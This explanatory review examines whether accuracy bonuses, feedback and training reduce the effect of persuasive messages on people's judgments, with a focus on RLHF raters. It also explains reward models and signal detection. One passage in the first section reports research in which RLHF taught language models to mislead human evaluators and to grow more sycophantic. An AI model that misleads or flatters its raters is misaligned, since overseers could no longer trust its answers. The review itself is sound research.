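# How pay for accuracy, feedback and training change the effect of persuasion on raters' judgments

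## Persuasion experiments, rating work and how to measure a change in judgment

Developers of AI systems depend on paid raters, also called annotators, to label, score or compare items. Often the items are answers from a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, and the developers use the judgments to train the model further. Researchers have found that text from such models can change people's minds, sometimes towards false conclusions. Most of that evidence comes from participants in online surveys, who earn nothing extra for being right and have no training in the judgments they make. Raters who are trained, checked and paid for correct answers might be harder to mislead.

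Research on misinformation, judgment, persuasion and AI-assisted annotation is relevant to three separate questions. The first is whether a bonus or a training course raises accuracy overall. The second is whether it also reduces the effect of a misleading message. The third is whether either result applies to professional raters, since it may have been tested only on survey participants.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

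The usual method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the standard version, described in the primer *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. This choice is called a preference rating. Developers collect many of these ratings and use them to fit a reward model, a second model that gives any response a single number as a score. They then adjust the language model so that its responses get higher scores.

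Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats as the canonical choice. If responses A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which presents an open dataset of human comparisons, did this by adding a layer to an existing language model. The layer turns the language model's internal representation of the end of a response into one number, the score.

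No step in the procedure checks whether an answer is true. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the fitted score approximates what people prefer, and the true reward is not observed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that raters work under instructions, time pressure and some ambiguity, and may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

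Persuasion can reverse which answer scores higher. Suppose 60% of raters pick the correct one of two answers. Its fitted score then leads by ln(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41. If the wrong answer comes with a more persuasive argument and only 45% pick the correct one, the lead becomes ln(0.45/0.55), or about −0.20, and training pushes the language model towards the wrong answer. Careless raters do less damage. If some of them clicked at random, the lead would shrink towards zero but keep its sign, and more ratings would make it detectable again. More ratings do not help when a persuasive text pulls most raters towards the wrong answer.

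It is a problem when a rater changes her mind for reasons unrelated to whether the answer is right. A rater who prefers an answer because its explanation taught her something true has done what the developers want.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguished actual correctness, the verdict of a human with limited time, and the automatic score that stands in for that verdict during training. In their experiments, RLHF raised human approval of the model's output by 6 to 14 percentage points with hardly any gain in correctness, even though the evaluators earned more for correct verdicts. The size of that result is doubtful. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that in the reading-comprehension task the reward model never saw the story, and the language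 model saw a version so shortened that about 86 to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. When they repaired one of the three setups and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Earlier studies cited in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) found that some forms of sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, can grow stronger after RLHF, perhaps because preference ratings favour agreeable responses.

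### What a persuasion experiment measures

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is one of the largest recent studies of persuasion by AI. It reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 "persuadees", the paper's term for the people being persuaded. All the persuadees came from Prolific, a website where researchers recruit survey participants, and earned about £12 an hour.

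In the first three experiments, each persuadee began by rating a British policy proposal on three items, each scored from 0 to 100, and the mean of the three was the measure of attitude. A web application then randomly assigned the persuadee to a text conversation with an AI or a human who argued for the proposal, or to a control conversation with an AI about a neutral topic. Persuadees did not learn which kind of partner they had. After a median of six turns and 14 minutes, they rated the proposal again. The persuasion effect is the difference in final attitude between persuadees who talked to a persuader and those in the control group, adjusted for initial attitude.

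| Persuader | Bonus for persuading | Persuasion effect (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| AI (first two experiments) | none | 13.9 |
| Random lay people | £10 for the top tenth | 4.7 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | prizes up to £1,000, plus about £8 a conversation | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | prizes up to £1,000 | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | prizes up to £1,000, plus about £8.50 a conversation | 8.3 |
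| The same debaters after coaching | prizes up to £1,000, plus about £10 a conversation | 9.7 |

All the bonuses in the table went to the persuaders. No persuadee earned more by holding a better-founded opinion or by noticing a false claim, and persuadees noticed very few. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with the persuadee's sense that the partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with attitude change. The number of checkable claims did predict the effect. The AI made about 37 per conversation, and when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to human message length and typing speed, it made about 12 and its effect fell by 4.2 points. For rating work, the insensitivity to false claims is the study's most worrying finding. It is also the one that pay for accuracy might most plausibly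 change, since these persuadees had no financial reason to check claims.

Among the persuadees who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading does little to protect ratings, because a rater records a verdict minutes after reading the text and developers train on that verdict. But the 13.9-point effect can't be assumed to apply to ratings, because a rater who compares two finished answers usually reads them once, without talking to their author for a quarter of an hour.

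Survey participants usually receive a flat fee, so pay alone does not separate them from professional raters. For example, Puebla, Ferrer-Urbina and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation*, paid people about 8 dollars to take part in a study in which they judged 32 headlines about COVID-19. The differences that could matter are whether the money depends on correct answers, whether anyone has trained the person for the task, and whether anyone checks the work. Hackenburg and colleagues screened persuadees for engagement with the task, but not for correctness. How far annotation jobs reward correct answers is a separate factual question.

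Participants cannot be paid for correct opinions on policy, because there is no correct answer to how strongly a person ought to support a proposal. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, observe that earlier persuasion studies typically did not reward participants for accurate decisions. They could offer such a reward only by using questions with verifiable answers. In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, persuadees decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity Save the Children, and a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence over the control group. The persuadees had their own money at stake, but no amount was the correct one to give, so the stake did not reward accuracy.

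Studies with an accuracy incentive, meaning a payment that depends on correct answers, are hard to compare with the best-known studies of AI persuasion, because they have to ask about facts while the best-known effects concern attitudes. If persuasion has a smaller effect in the studies that pay for accuracy, the cause may be the pay or the subject matter. Only an experiment that varies the pay and keeps the questions the same can separate the two. Preference ratings can involve both facts and attitudes, and raters can check the central part of a comparison between two computer programs but very little of a comparison between two condolence letters.

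### Moderation: a difference between two effects

A moderator is a condition that makes an effect larger or smaller. To find out whether accuracy pay moderates persuasion, an experimenter needs four groups: people on a flat fee with and without the persuasive message, and people on accuracy pay with and without it. Each pair yields a persuasion effect, and moderation is the difference between the two:

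moderation = (effect under accuracy pay) − (effect under a flat fee)

The ratio of the same two effects is the remaining share, the portion of the persuasion effect that survives the pay.

These invented figures show the percentage of correct answers in such an experiment, with three different outcomes for the groups on accuracy pay.

| Group | No message | Misleading message | Persuasion effect | Remaining share |
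|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 60 | 45 | 15 points | – |
| Accuracy pay, outcome A | 70 | 55 | 15 points | 1.00 |
| Accuracy pay, outcome B | 75 | 55 | 20 points | 1.33 |
| Accuracy pay, outcome C | 64 | 55 | 9 points | 0.60 |

In all three outcomes, accuracy pay raises the share of correct answers among people who saw the misleading message from 45 to 55%. An experiment that included only these people would show the same ten-point gain each time. But compared with its effect without accuracy pay, the message lowers accuracy by the same amount in A, more in B and less in C. Average accuracy is highest in B, even though the persuasion effect is largest there. Paid participants in B try harder, which helps them more when they work alone than when they see a misleading argument.

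Moderation is also hard to detect. With a fixed number of participants in equal groups, the standard error of a difference between two effects is twice that of a single effect. Detecting a halving of the persuasion effect therefore requires about 16 times as many participants as detecting the effect itself. Many studies have far fewer, and failing to find moderation in a small sample is weak evidence that there is none.

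In a real example from Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI's lead over human persuaders varied with two of 14 persuadee characteristics after a correction for multiple tests. These were starting attitude and knowledge of the issue. The lead was 7.0 points among less knowledgeable persuadees and 5.4 among more knowledgeable ones. This lead can narrow without the AI's own effect getting smaller, so the difference doesn't prove that teaching people makes them resistant. Knowledge also wasn't assigned at random, and people who know more about an issue differ from others in many ways. Experimenters can, however, assign pay and training at random.

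### Discernment and response bias

Much of the research on pay and training asks people to sort true statements from false ones. In these studies, belief in falsehoods can fall either because people have become better at telling true from false or because they have started to doubt everything. The ability to tell true from false is called discernment, and a general tendency to call items true, or false, regardless of their truth is called response bias.

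Signal detection theory, a method that began in the study of perception, gives each a number. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues, in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification of Fake News*, applied it to news. Let H be the share of true items that a person calls true, and F the share of false items that the same person calls true. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

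The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that 0.50 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1 and 0.16 becomes about −1. The formulas assume two bell curves along a scale of how true an item seems, one for the false items and one for the true. The distance between their peaks is d′. A person who cannot tell the items apart has a d′ of zero, and one with H at 0.99 and F at 0.01 has a d′ of 4.65. The value of c is how true an item must seem before the person accepts it, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. A c of zero means no bias, a positive c means a leaning towards "false" and a negative c means a leaning towards "true".

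Suppose people rate 70% of true items and 30% of false items as true before a treatment, and 55% and 18% afterwards.

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.52 | −0.52 | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| After | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.13 | −0.92 | 1.04 | 0.39 |

Belief in false items has dropped by 12 percentage points because people now reject more items overall, both true and false. Their c has risen from 0 to about 0.4, while d′ has barely changed. With equal numbers of true and false items, their overall accuracy falls from 70% to 68.5%.

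Researchers have also found this pattern in real studies. Psychological inoculation warns people about misleading claims before they encounter them. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* used a signal detection analysis because recent studies had found that such warnings may make people more willing to call any statement false. In its data, participants whose warning stressed accuracy did slightly better on false statements that favoured delaying climate action, but no better on the other three kinds of statement, including false statements that favoured acting. Gawronski, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem*, add another factor, the tendency to accept what agrees with one's own views. An average value of c can hide this tendency, since a person may be lenient towards one side's claims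 and strict towards the other's.

In preference ratings, a rater chooses the better of two responses and applies the same general strictness to both, so the strictness cancels out. If one response is true and the other false, and the rater picks whichever seems truer, the probability of a correct choice under the signal detection model is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. For the people in the example, that is about 77% both before and after the treatment. A treatment that only makes people more suspicious would therefore not change these comparisons, although it would change the verdicts of raters who pass or fail one answer at a time.

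## Paying people to judge news and science claims correctly

Several teams have paid participants to correctly judge news headlines and scientific claims that experts had checked, so the right answers were known. None of these experiments compares people who saw a persuasive message with people who did not, so they can't measure a persuasion effect or the share of it that remains when people are paid. They do show how much a bonus improves accuracy and which errors it removes.

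### A dollar for correct verdicts on headlines

*Accuracy and social motivations shape judgements of (mis)information* (Rathje et al., 2023) reports four experiments with 3,364 participants in the United States. Each participant judged 16 political headlines, eight true and eight false. In an earlier test, Democrats had found half of the true headlines and half of the false ones more believable than Republicans had, and Republicans had found the rest more believable. Participants had 60 seconds per headline to rate its accuracy on a six-point scale and say how likely they would be to share it.

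Participants paid for accuracy earned a dollar for 15 or 16 correct answers and 50 cents for 13 or 14. A rating counted as correct if it fell on the same side of the scale's midpoint as the verdict of non-partisan fact-checkers. The control group did the same task but was not told about a bonus.

The main measure, truth discernment, was the number of true headlines a participant rated as true minus the number of false headlines they rated as true. The partisan gap was the number of headlines they rated as true that suited their own party minus the number that suited the other party.

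| Experiment | Discernment, no bonus | Discernment, bonus | Partisan gap, no bonus | Partisan gap, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.43 | 3.01 | 1.91 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 2.02 | 3.01 | 1.72 | 1.26 |
| 3, outlet named | 2.30 | 2.76 | 1.75 | 1.17 |
| 3, outlet hidden | 2.00 | 2.15 | 1.75 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 2.07 | 2.75 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

The partisan gap shrank by about 30% each time. Accuracy improved more modestly. In the pooled data from 2,092 participants, people who weren't offered a bonus got about 64% of the headlines right and people who were got about 68%, a difference of roughly two-thirds of a headline out of 16. The average participant offered the 50-cent bonus still fell about two correct answers short of earning it.

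### Little change in belief in false headlines

The pooled data also show where the extra correct answers came from. These are the percentages of headlines that participants rated as true:

| Headline | No bonus | Bonus | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, suits the other party | 37.4 | 51.7 | +14.3 |
| True, suits own party | 61.9 | 66.9 | +5.1 |
| False, suits the other party | 12.4 | 15.5 | +3.2 |
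| False, suits own party | 32.3 | 31.3 | −1.0 |

Most of the gain came from people accepting true news that favoured their opponents. The effect was 0.47 standard deviations for that news, compared with 0.17 for true news that favoured their own party. Neither change for false headlines was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

A second analysis found evidence that the bonus slightly increased belief in false headlines that suited the other party. The Bayes factor was 11.43, meaning the data were about 11 times as probable if the bonus had an effect as if it had none. For false headlines that suited the participant's own party, the data were about 14 times as probable if the bonus had no effect. When Rathje and colleagues tested each headline separately, belief rose for all eight true headlines and did not fall significantly for any false one. The share of participants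 who believed one false headline, about a woman who claimed to have had Donald Trump's child, rose from 11% to 17%.

Participants without a bonus already rejected 78% of the false headlines but accepted only half of the true ones, so they had more room to improve there. That can't fully explain the bonus's uneven effect, because they also believed nearly a third of the false headlines that suited their own party, and the bonus barely changed that figure. This is discouraging for rating work, because a rater misled by a persuasive answer has accepted an attractive falsehood, and the dollar bonus did not measurably reduce errors of that sort.

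In a signal detection analysis, the bonus raised d′, the measure of discernment, from 0.63 to 0.90 for headlines that suited the other party and from 0.72 to 0.87 for those that suited the participant's own. The threshold c for the other party's headlines fell from 0.62 to 0.41, so participants also became readier to believe them. (In a letter to the journal's reviewers the researchers described this threshold as having risen, but the averages show a fall.)

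Only the rise in d′ would help someone who compares two responses. The signal detection model predicts that people asked to pick the true headline from a pair that suited the other party would be right 67% of the time without the bonus and 74% with it. For pairs that suited their own party, it predicts 69% and 73%. These predictions are rough because each participant judged only four headlines in each category.

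### A bonus for knowing what one's party likes

In the second experiment, with 998 participants, Rathje and colleagues added a bonus of up to a dollar for predicting which headlines would please the participant's own party. They meant it to imitate social media, where people post what their friends will like. One group could earn only this bonus, and another could also earn the accuracy bonus.

Discernment was 2.02 with no bonus, 3.01 with the accuracy bonus, 1.78 with the party bonus and 2.42 with both. Participants with both bonuses scored significantly lower than those with the accuracy bonus alone, and not significantly higher than those with none. The party bonus also made people say they would share more news that suited their side, whether true or false.

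The party bonus did not significantly change the effect of the accuracy bonus (interaction p = 0.237). The data fit a simpler account, in which thinking about what the party would like lowered discernment by some amount whether or not participants were also paid for accuracy. The money may not have been responsible, because participants in both groups with the party bonus had to answer an extra question about each headline's appeal before they judged its accuracy, and that question alone may have distracted them.

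### Careful thought or fewer insincere answers

A bonus can raise the number of correct answers without changing what anybody believes. Some partisans may know that a headline is true but call it false because it embarrasses their side, which political scientists call expressive responding or partisan cheerleading. A bonus gives them a reason to answer truthfully. Others may take the bonus as a cue to report what they expect fact-checkers to think, regardless of what they believe. A competing explanation is that people paid for accuracy examine the evidence more carefully and change their minds.

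Rathje and colleagues asked participants whether their answers reflected what they believed. In the second experiment, 4.5% of those without the accuracy bonus admitted calling an article true or false because they liked or disliked it. In the last three experiments, 2.6% of those with the bonus admitted trying to earn more by giving an answer they did not believe.

In the peer review file of *Accuracy and Social Motivations Shape Judgements of (Mis)Information*, one reviewer objected to this evidence and called the direct question naive. If about one person in 20 was willing to confess, the reviewer asked, how many others did the same thing without admitting it? The reviewer compared this with the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, in which many more people endorse evolution when asked what is true "according to scientists". On this view, conservatives responded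 more strongly to the bonus because they already knew that some of the views they expressed were wrong.

The researchers responded by adding the fourth experiment, in which one group received no bonus but read a message asking them to be as accurate as possible. The message also described accuracy as a value that both parties share and warned that spreading fake news damages a person's reputation. Belief in true headlines that suited the other party rose from 35.2% to 44.0%, compared with 49.2% under the bonus. The researchers argued that a wish for money could not explain the entire effect, since nobody in this group earned money for agreeing with fact-checkers.

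That is correct about money, but the experiment does not settle the dispute. The message also promised participants a score at the end based on fact-checkers' verdicts, so anyone who wanted a good score had the same reason to guess those verdicts as someone paid for accuracy. The warning about reputation may also have discouraged insincere partisan answers without making anyone think harder. The reviewer who raised the objection did not assess the revised paper in the second round.

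Neither explanation fully fits the pooled results. Cheerleading cannot explain the five-point rise in belief in true headlines that suited the participant's own party, because people who cheer for their side would already call those headlines true. If cheerleading were the explanation, people paid for accuracy should also have stopped endorsing false headlines that suited their party, and they did not. Response times rose from 14.4 to 16.3 seconds per headline, which gives some support to the idea that people thought harder. But two seconds allows little extra thought, and more careful reading should also have helped people spot some of the false headlines.

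Part of the improvement may also come from small shifts around the middle of the scale, because moving from "slightly inaccurate" to "slightly accurate" was enough to turn a wrong answer into a right one under the payment rule. When Rathje and colleagues used the full six-point ratings, the effect on discernment fell from 0.29 to 0.16 standard deviations.

Which account is right matters a great deal for professional raters. Suppose a Republican knows that an embarrassing story about Trump is true but marks it as false, then marks it as true when a dollar is at stake. Her recorded accuracy has improved, though she has learned nothing and examined nothing more closely. A rater who compares two explanations of a tax rule has no party line to defend and already reports what she thinks, so accuracy pay can improve her answers only by making her work more carefully. Pay also has no sincere partisan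 bias to correct in this task, such as a habit of searching for faults only in the other side's news. Insincere answers and sincere bias could both still affect a rater who judges answers about politics.

In the table of headlines, the bonus raised the share of correct answers by about 3 percentage points for headlines that suited participants' own party, compared with about 5.5 points for headlines that suited the other party. The smaller figure is probably closer to the effect the same dollar bonus would have on someone with no side to take, because participants had little partisan reason to deny true news that suited them. This is a rough estimate, since people are not neutral about their own party's news either.

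Another reviewer, Alexander Bor, questioned how Rathje and colleagues measured partisan bias. Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had earlier compared how well people tell true headlines from false ones when the headlines favour their own side and when they favour the other. By that measure, people are slightly more discerning about news that suits them, and Pennycook and Rand doubt that "bias" is the right word for differences in belief. When Rathje and colleagues reanalysed their data using this measure, the difference was small without the bonus and absent with it. The choice of measure therefore affects how large a role partisanship seems to play, but not whether the bonus had an effect.

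People paid for accuracy may also have relied more on the names of news outlets. In the third experiment, the bonus raised belief in the other party's true headlines from 39% to 51% when the outlet's name appeared beside the headline. Without the name, the rise was smaller and not statistically significant. A recognisable name such as CBS News is a useful clue to accuracy, and an answer from a language model usually has no such label. The comparison is inconclusive because the researchers estimated that they needed about 2,560 participants to detect a change in the bonus's effect on discernment, and they had 921.

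### Scientific claims and the search for evidence

Claims about science are a better test of whether paying for accuracy works when people are less committed to a side. In *Lateral reading and monetary incentives to spot disinformation about science*, Panizza, Ronzani and colleagues (2022) showed British participants one Facebook post each, about climate change, COVID-19, or health and nutrition. Participants rated how scientifically valid the post's claims were. They could take as long as they liked and leave the page to look things up. A correct rating doubled their fee, which was £0.70 in the first experiment.

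The researchers also tested a short lesson, which some participants saw in a pop-up window before the post appeared. It gave tips drawn from the habits of professional fact-checkers, including lateral reading (leaving a page to find out what other sites report about it) and click restraint (looking through the search results before opening any).

The first experiment used posts from both familiar and unfamiliar outlets. In the control group, 78.2% of participants judged their post correctly, compared with 80.1% of those offered the bonus and 78.1% of those who saw the pop-up. The bonus had a significant effect only on a finer score that gave extra credit for confidence in a correct answer. Many participants seem to have judged the outlet rather than the claim. Two posts reported the same scientific article in similar words, but 91% of participants judged the BBC News post correctly, compared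 with 77% for the *Daily Mail* post.

Panizza and colleagues therefore used only little-known outlets in the second experiment, which had 3,003 participants and six posts.

| Group | Correct verdicts (%) | Median time on the post (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus, no pop-up | 64.6 | 33 |
| Pop-up only | 66.2 | 34 |
| Bonus only | 71.2 | 48 |
| Bonus and pop-up | 72.9 | 58 |

The bonus raised accuracy by 6.6 points. The pop-up raised it by 1.6 points, which could be chance. The pop-up's effect on the finer score was barely significant in the main analysis (p = 0.034) and fell just short when the researchers allowed for differences between posts (p = 0.052). Together the two added 8.3 points, almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the bonus did not noticeably increase the pop-up's effect.

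The pop-up nevertheless roughly tripled the odds that a participant reported using both fact-checking techniques, while the bonus about doubled them. Some of these reports were false, since 22% of the people in the control group who claimed to have used the techniques had never left the study page, but excluding such cases did not change the pattern. People who used the techniques were more accurate, though they may have been more careful to begin with. The pop-up was also a very weak form of training. Participants read it for about 11 seconds, and Panizza and colleagues point out that successful versions of these lessons have been full courses.

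Ronzani, Panizza and colleagues (2024) repeated the bonus in an experiment with 3,999 British participants and ten posts from little-known outlets (*How different incentives reduce scientific misinformation online*, *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*). The average score rose from 3.87 without a bonus to 4.22 with one, on a scale from 1 to 6 that again rewarded confidence in correct answers.

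Extra searching explains little of the 0.35-point gain. The bonus raised the share of participants who reported using a fact-checking technique by only four percentage points, and 85% of those who could earn it still reported using none. Users of the techniques scored 0.54 points higher than non-users. Even if the techniques caused that entire difference, four more users per hundred would add only about 0.02 points to the average. The rest of the gain presumably came from closer attention to the post or greater confidence in answers that were already correct.

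The science experiments are better evidence that accuracy pay has a real effect than the experiments with political headlines. Climate change and COVID-19 also divide people politically, but many of the posts gave participants no party to support, and the bonus still worked. People also spent about 45% more time on a post when they could earn the bonus. It is uncertain how far this applies to rating work, because each participant made a single judgment that could double their fee, while a rater makes many in a row. Raters also differ in how much they can look up, and accuracy pay may be much less useful when an answer can't be checked.

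### Unpaid messages and social rewards

Reminding people to think about accuracy costs almost nothing. Panizza and colleagues cite laboratory and field studies where these reminders made people less willing to share false news, or possibly more willing to share true news. Those studies were about sharing, and users may not be thinking about truth when they share. Someone asked to judge whether a claim is true already has to consider its accuracy, so a reminder adds less.

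Stronger unpaid messages had slightly less than half the effect of money. In the fourth headline experiment, the message about shared values and reputation had 47% of the bonus's effect on discernment, though the improvement was not statistically significant. Ronzani and colleagues told one group that around seven in ten earlier participants had answered correctly and asked, "What about you?" This raised the average score by 0.14 points, 40% of the gain from the bonus. Telling another group that later participants would see their evaluations had no significant effect. Challenging people to match others' performance therefore did more than appealing to how their judgments might affect others.

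Social approval can also serve as a reward. *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms to halt the spread of misinformation* (Globig, Holtz and Sharot, 2023) tested this in six experiments with 951 participants on a simulated social network. In one experiment, participants saw 100 posts, half of which were false, and chose whether to share each one. After sharing, some saw how many other users had clicked "trust" or "distrust", some saw the number of "likes" or "dislikes", and others saw no reactions. Trust reactions were a better guide than likes to whether a post was true, so they gave participants who wanted approval more reason to share true posts.

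People shared a higher percentage of true posts than of false ones, by 18 percentage points with the trust or distrust counts and by about 8.5 points with likes, dislikes or no reactions. This is a large change in sharing, but people can improve what they share without changing what they believe. They can also judge accuracy better without sharing much better. In the pooled headline data, paying for accurate judgments improved sharing by only 0.10 standard deviations.

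At the end, Globig and colleagues asked participants to rate how accurate the posts were, from 0 to 100. The average error was 47.2 points in the groups shown trust or distrust counts and 50.6 in those shown likes or dislikes. Answering 50 every time would have given an error of 50, so participants did not judge well with either kind of feedback. Beliefs became more accurate in three of the four experiments that measured them, but the reason is unclear. Participants had seen how many people trusted or distrusted the posts they shared, and they may simply have remembered those reactions.

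## When pay fails to help, and when it makes a message more persuasive

A bonus made people several points more accurate about science posts from little-known outlets, but it barely changed their belief in false headlines that suited their party. *The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 experiments that varied how much people could earn for good performance. The most common result was no change in average performance.

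### Effort and skill

Camerer and Hogarth explain the mixed results with three terms from economics. Labour is a person's mental effort. Capital is what the person knows how to do, including rules of thumb, methods of calculation and experience with the task. Production is what the task requires. A bonus can increase labour at once, but capital takes days of practice or years of education to build. Extra effort therefore improves a judgment only if the person already has the necessary skill and information.

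In one experiment in the review, Libby and Lipe had people study 28 checks that an accountant might look for when auditing a firm. Some earned a flat fee, while others earned ten cents for each item they remembered and could win a further $5. Those on performance pay worked about three minutes longer and recalled 12.0 items, against 9.8 for those on the flat fee. When people only had to recognise the items on a new list, the scores were 16.3 and 15.8. Effort helps people search their memory, but it adds little when the item is already in front of them.

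Effort can also lower performance. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to predict which students had won honours, and gave them a formula that was right 70% of the time. Unpaid participants generally used the formula and got 66% right. Participants who earned ten cents a prediction tended to rely on their own judgment instead and got 63% right. The difference is small, and Camerer and Hogarth warn that many studies reporting harm from pay have unclear results.

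Two rating errors show how this applies to annotation. In the first, an answer contains a typing mistake that the rater would recognise if she looked at the word. In the second, an answer contains a plausible false claim about drug interactions, and the rater knows no pharmacology. Suppose a bonus raises the share of raters who read every line from 50% to 80%. The other figures here are also invented:

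| Error | Caught by skimmers | Caught by careful readers | Caught before the bonus | Caught with the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing mistake | 40% | 90% | 65% | 80% |
| False claim in an unfamiliar field | 10% | 12% | 11% | 11.6% |

With the same increase in effort, raters catch 15 more typing mistakes per hundred but less than one more false claim per hundred. If raters can look things up, skill at searching also counts as capital, and they could catch more of the false claims in the second row.

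The evidence for this account is uneven. Camerer and Hogarth reviewed studies they happened to know and studies from four economics journals, and they ask readers to treat the review as an informed essay. In another review they cite, by Jenkins and colleagues, 41 studies measured how much people produced and only six measured how well they did it. Pay had weak effects in those six. A more serious problem is that researchers can make the account fit almost any result afterwards by assuming that participants had the needed skill only when pay helped. To test the account properly, they have to establish beforehand what people know, or give the missing knowledge to randomly chosen participants.

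### A month's income for a correct answer

Perhaps the bonuses in these experiments were too small. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Each student answered two questions without a bonus, then two on a different kind of problem with a bonus. The researchers picked one of the second two at random and paid either about $1.30 or about $130 for a correct answer. The larger sum was more than the median student's monthly income. The researchers randomized the size of the bonus by session.

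The problems came from four well-known lines of research on errors in reasoning:

- **The Cognitive Reflection Test** uses questions with a tempting wrong answer. A bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10, but it costs 5.
- **Base-rate problems** ask, for example, how likely a woman is to have breast cancer after a positive scan. If 1% of women have it, and the scan is positive for 80% of those who do and 9.6% of those who do not, the answer is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.095), or about 7.8%. People usually guess much higher.
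- **The Wason selection task** asks which cards a person must turn over to find out whether a rule holds.
- **Anchoring questions** test whether an irrelevant number, called an anchor, pulls estimates towards itself.

Students offered the large bonus spent 39% longer on the questions than those offered the small one. Their answers were hardly better.

| Task | Correct with $1.30 bonus (%) | Change with $130 bonus (points) | Largest gain compatible with the data (points) |
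|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 38 | +9.9 | 18 |
| Base rates, given as percentages | 11 | −2.7 | 4 |
| Base rates, given as numbers of people | 25 | +7.5 | 18 |
| Card task with numbers and colours | 19 | −4.8 | 3 |
| Card task about the drinking age | 59 | +2.8 | 14 |

Only the change in the Cognitive Reflection Test was statistically significant. This fits the effort-and-skill account, because a student who checks the tempting answer can see that a ball at 10 and a bat at 110 do not add up to 110, but rereading the cancer problem does not teach anyone how to combine the percentages. Enke and colleagues also found that an extra minute on a question was associated with only about one percentage point more correct answers. The experimental economists and students they asked for predictions expected performance to improve by about a quarter between the small bonus and the large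 one.

The anchoring result is the most relevant to persuasion because it measures how much an irrelevant number changes people's answers. Students turned the last digit of their phone number and their year of birth into a number near 20 or near 80, then estimated quantities such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. Each additional point in the irrelevant number raised the estimate by 0.49 points with the small bonus and by about 0.51 with a bonus a hundred times as large. The remaining share of the effect (large bonus divided by small) was therefore about 1.03, with a margin of error from roughly 0.7 to 1.4. The larger bonus reduced the effect by about a third at most, and may not have reduced it at all.

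The experiment is less informative about long rating shifts. Students answered four questions in a session of about an hour, which leaves little time to get bored. Camerer and Hogarth list dull clerical work among the kinds of task where pay helps, because it keeps people diligent after their interest fades. Rating hundreds of answers may be similar. They also found that moving from no performance pay to a little makes a difference more often than moving from a little to a lot. In Nairobi, students took about as long with the small bonus as with none, but that comparison was not randomized, since the unpaid questions always came first.

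### Statements that people have seen before

People tend to believe a statement more if they have already seen it, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) list earlier studies that found the effect even when a statement contradicted what participants knew, or when someone had told them it was false.

Speckmann and Unkelbach (2021), in *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect*, tested whether pay would remove the effect in 321 people recruited on a university campus in Germany. Participants first read 60 trivia statements for 1.5 seconds each, knowing that half were false. They then judged those 60 statements and 60 new ones as true or false. One group had no bonus. A second gained 5 cents for each correct answer and lost 5 cents for each wrong one, and a third gained or lost 10 cents. The maximum bonus was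 therefore €6 or €12, on top of a €4 fee.

Participants called 63.3% of the repeated statements true, compared with 50.7% of the new ones. Those with a bonus took about half a second longer per answer, but the effect of repetition was 12.1 points with a bonus and 13.4 without, so about 90% of it remained. Even that small reduction is doubtful, because Speckmann and Unkelbach found it in an unplanned comparison, and a Bayesian analysis favoured no difference by a factor of about six. They also cite an unpublished study by Brashier and Rand that paid for one randomly chosen judgment out of 16 and also found that pay did not reduce the effect.

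Participants without a bonus got 52.5% of their answers right, when guessing would have given 50%. They knew very little about the statements and had switched off their phones, so trying harder could do little to improve their accuracy. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether pay helps people who don't know the answer, but it cannot show whether pay protects people who know it.

Repetition could affect how raters compare two AI responses. A general tendency to judge claims "true" cancels out in a comparison, but familiarity may favour only one response. If the false response contains a popular misconception and the true one contains an unfamiliar fact, the false response has the advantage, and this experiment gives little reason to expect that a bonus would remove it.

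### Supplying the missing information

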